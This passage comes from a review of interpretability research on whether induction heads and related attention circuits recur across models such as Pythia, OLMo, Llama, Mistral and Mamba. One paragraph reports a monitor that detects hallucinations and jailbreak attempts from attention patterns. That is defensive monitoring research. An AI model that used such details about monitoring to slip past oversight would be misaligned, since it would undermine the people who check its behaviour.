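|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The main weakness is that even the intact models nearly always failed. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before the ablation and one after it. Guessing would succeed about once in 10,000 sequences, so the models could clearly do some induction, but with so few correct answers, the comparison with random heads is important.

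That comparison is clearest in OLMo 1B, despite its low starting accuracy. In eight further tests, Xu removed random sets of at least as many heads, and the model still got between 15 and 39 sequences right. The comparison is much less reliable in Pythia 1B, where the effects of removing random heads varied widely. In OLMoE, removing four random heads caused nearly three-quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads. Xu attributes this to other heads with induction-like attention in the same layers.

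Ordinary text gives better evidence about OLMoE. Xu tested the model on web text at places where the next token had already appeared in the context. Removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy there 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

The low scores may be due more to the test than to the models. The test has only one matching token, surrounded by random tokens, and Oskin found that heads in Mistral-7B respond much more strongly to longer matches. Removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy to 36 percent, so the intact model may often find B without ranking it first.

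The number of heads in each circuit also depends on the cut-off. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each have three heads with a ratio of at least 50, but two heads account for almost the whole effect in OLMo, while in Pythia, Xu had to remove six heads to lower accuracy to 0.05 percent and 11 to lower it to zero. All three models have 16 layers, but their induction heads are in different sets of layers. Counting from 0, these are layers 4 and 7 in Pythia, layers 2, 4 and 12 in OLMo, and layers 5, 7, 9 and 12 in OLMoE.

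To look for the other half of the standard circuit, Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each model. Induction accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3 percent in OLMoE, which fits the standard account of induction. But the accuracies Xu lists for removing random heads are identical to those in the first experiment, so they do not look like a separate control. That experiment removed only three or four heads, partly from other layers.

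### Different patterns for the same composed task

Models that agree on induction can still differ on tasks that combine several operations. In a companion paper, Xu studied four such tasks in the same three models: indirect-object identification, choosing a greater number, continuing a series, and tracking which value belongs to which variable. Xu reports that the attention pattern whose heads mattered most for a task differed between model families. Searching for heads with four relevant patterns, Xu found three different main circuits for the same task.

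This seems to conflict with the stable indirect-object algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Tigges and colleagues compared sizes within one family and measured whether known head types accounted for most of each step. Xu looked for the single pattern with the largest causal effect. Two models could both use induction heads and S-inhibition heads, but one could depend more on the first type and the other on the second. The algorithm's outline could then carry over between families even though ablating one head type would affect each model quite differently.

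### Why head positions do not transfer

Some pairs of models have the same number of layers and heads, which makes it possible to compare them position by position. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, did this with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They used a measure of how much each head looks back at the prompt while the model is writing:

ρ = P / (P + R)

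P is the head's average attention per prompt token, and R is its average attention per token of the response so far. Low values can be a sign that the model is making something up.

Both models described a restaurant and wrongly stated that it kept the same hours from Monday to Sunday. At the word "Sunday", the correlation between the two models' values of ρ across all 1,024 head positions was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for instance, had a value near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. The correlation was similarly low for 104 words that both models hallucinated, with an average of 0.07 and a maximum of 0.19.

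We should expect a low correlation, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. But if late layers attended to the prompt much more than early layers in both models, the correlation would be positive regardless of the numbering. The low correlation therefore also suggests that these models share no strong depth trend in ρ. It does not show whether their induction heads are at similar depths, because ρ does not measure induction.

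Induction heads can keep their positions when one model starts from another's weights. Xu studied a 124-million-parameter model trained on one text collection and then on another. The same five heads met the induction cut-off before and after the switch. This is a mild test, because both collections are English web text and the second stage covered only about 0.5 billion tokens.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also built a monitor that ignores the numbering of heads. It learns to detect hallucinations and jailbreak attempts from labelled examples of several models' attention, and then works on a new model without further training. In tests on 16 models, it beat the strongest earlier method by up to 14 points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It also did better than a classifier that first tried to match heads between models. These results suggest that different models share useful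 attention patterns, but the monitor also uses the model's token probabilities, so some of the information that transfers may not come from attention.

### Shared profiles without shared importance

Researchers can also give several models the same task and group heads by what they attend to, rather than by position. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used a pattern-completion task in which, for example, AAABAAA should continue with B. They compared heads' outputs with recordings of human brain activity during the same task and examined the 20 most similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B.

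Seven of these heads formed a group that attended mainly to repeated symbols (the repetition profile). Nine attended to the symbol that appeared only once (the novelty profile). The team then grouped heads independently in each of 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Among the three largest groups in each model, they found a novelty-like profile in all 17 models and a repetition-like profile in 13.

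This result is less surprising than it sounds because, on average, about 47 percent of a model's heads matched the novelty profile. About nine of 20 randomly chosen heads would therefore match it. The 17 models are also closely related, since nearly all are versions of Llama or Qwen. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the right answer, so a head with this profile could be attending to the answer rather than to novelty.

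The novelty profile was more widespread than the repetition profile, but its heads contributed less to the task. Removing the heads that best matched it did less damage on average than removing random heads. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11 percentage points more than removing random heads, compared with 43 points for function-vector heads. Pinier and colleagues warn that heads with similar attention profiles need not perform the same computation.

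Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named heads for their apparent roles. (This is not the Chen who traced induction heads to training examples.) The team studied two sizes of Qwen3, along with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt stated that A is true and B is false, defined C as "not A or not B", and asked whether C was true. The researchers found three roles in all four models:

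- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas that separate parts of the prompt.
- Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within one part of the prompt and pass it to the end of that part.
- Fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the question or the logical expression back to "true" and "false".

The attention patterns recurred across models more reliably than their causal effects. In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one by 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing 64 transmission heads lowered it by 0.72 and removing 64 splitting heads by 0.39, while removing heads with none of these roles raised it by 0.04. In Llama, removing eight heads lowered accuracy from about 60 to 55 percent, and removing more made little difference, so the roles were hard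 to tell apart. In Mistral, removing heads outside the three roles also hurt performance badly.

The weak results in Llama may partly reflect how poorly it did the task. Guessing between true and false would be right half the time, so accuracy had little room to fall from 60 percent. Chen and colleagues identified the roles using only problems that a model solved in both the original and corrupted versions. When the facts came first, Qwen3 solved both versions of about 75 percent of the problems, while Llama and Mistral each did so for less than 40 percent.

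The number of roles also depends on how researchers classify the heads. Chen and colleagues cite work by Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues, who studied simpler logic problems in Mistral-7B and two Gemma models and sorted the heads into four kinds, which locate rules, move information, process it and choose the answer. Finding the same three roles in several models is evidence that those attention patterns recur, but it doesn't mean models naturally divide the work into three parts.

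### How Mamba performs induction without attention heads

A model with no attention heads can still perform induction. Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a running state of fixed size, which each layer updates at every token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction through a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with 24 layers. (This Wang did not lead the indirect-object study.)

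Each layer first combines the current token with the three before it, an operation called local convolution. It then updates its state. In simplified form:

cᵢ = f(xᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₃)

hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the layer's input at position i, cᵢ is the combined input, and hᵢ is the state. F_a determines how much of each part of the old state to keep, F_b determines what to add, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by a vector calculated from cᵢ. This vector acts somewhat like an attention head's query.

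On the text A B C … A, induction works as follows:

1. At C, the convolution combines information about A and B.
2. Layer 17 adds this information to its state.
3. The state carries it forward to the end of the text.
4. At the final A, the layer retrieves the information about B, which makes B more likely to come next.

Wang and colleagues found these steps by patching. They ran the model on a second text with a different token in place of B, then copied its state from just before the final A into the original run, one layer at a time. Swapping the state of layer 17 reduced the logit of B most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had very little. Within layer 17, the information entered the state mainly at C. Changing either A or B in the input to the convolution there also had a large effect, so the model needed both.

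The convolution acts as a previous-token head, so a single layer can perform both steps of induction, as in the one-layer transformers with smeared keys.

In a sequence A B C, Mamba stores the pair A B at C, one position later than a standard induction circuit does, even though its convolution already has both tokens available at B. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know why it develops. They also saw signs of it in the indirect-object task.

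They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Their evidence supports a broad similarity, since both kinds of model store B together with the preceding token, A, and later use A to retrieve B. They acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the circuits are. The models also differ in storage, because a transformer keeps a separate key and value for every position, while Mamba must fit all its records into a state of fixed size. This might limit how well Mamba retrieves older pairs, which would fit the poor results of models without attention in Gonon and colleagues' experiments.

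The team did measure the similarity of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and Pythia 160M, two models trained on the same text, and found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with each Pythia feature. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds. By this measure, changing the architecture reduced similarity only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark.

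Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. On this scale, Mamba's layer 17 corresponds to layer 8 or 9 of Pythia 160M. Xu had nearly eliminated induction in that model by removing one head in layer 5 and one in layer 8.

### Induction heads with compressed keys and values

A smaller change in architecture keeps the attention heads but limits what they can read. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, all the heads in a layer calculate their values and most of each key from one compressed vector:

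c = W_down x

k = W_K c,  v = W_V c

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and each head has its own W_K and W_V. The formula leaves out normalisation and a separate part of the key that encodes position. Storing c instead of every head's keys and values saves memory when the model generates long texts.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind with 24 layers of eight heads each. The compressed vector had 128 numbers, compared with 512 in the residual stream. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12.

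They suggest that compression encourages induction heads to form together. An induction head's keys and values carry information about different tokens, and both must pass through the same compressed vector. Making room for this information in just one layer might be more efficient. But they also found that the model used only 46 percent of the available dimensions on average, so space does not seem especially scarce.

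Induction heads can also cluster without compression. In the ordinary 124-million-parameter model that Xu studied, four of the five induction heads were in layer 8 and the other was in layer 7. S and colleagues did not train an ordinary model on the same text for comparison. Their result comes from one model trained with one seed, so the clustering could be due to chance, the training data or the compression.

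The heads themselves also need further testing. Their induction scores were only 0.19 to 0.25 on 50 passages from simple children's stories. These aren't comparable with scores on repeated random tokens, because ordinary passages contain fewer exact matches. Three strong previous-token heads in layers 2, 3 and 10 could supply the information a standard induction circuit needs, but the team did not trace the connection or ablate the induction heads.

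### What recurs under each kind of change

The table covers the five ways two models can match, for each of the four ways they can differ. Entries are about induction heads unless they name another type or task, because induction has the broadest evidence.

| Kind of match | New seed | Different size | Different family | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address (layer and head number) | Not preserved, unless the models start from the same trained weights | No fixed correspondence | No match in one attention measure, even with identical numbers of layers and heads | Does not apply to Mamba |
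| Presence | Yes, in the small models tested | Yes in Pythia, along with three other types; GPT-2 Large lacks successor heads | Yes, in every family tested | Yes in one model with compressed keys and values; Mamba performs induction without heads |
| Number and depth | Both vary; depth is only loosely preserved | Circuits for other tasks tend to grow with size | Number depends on the cut-off; depth varies widely | All five heads in one layer with compression; mainly one layer in Mamba |
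| Algorithm | Not directly compared | Similar outline for indirect objects from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Previous-token heads seem necessary in three models; composed tasks may use different patterns | Similar outline in Mamba, with later storage; not traced with compression |
| Causal role | Varies for indirect objects; not compared for induction | Contribution to few-shot accuracy appears smaller in larger models | Needed for a synthetic test in three models, with weak controls in two | Layer 17 matters in Mamba; not tested with compression |
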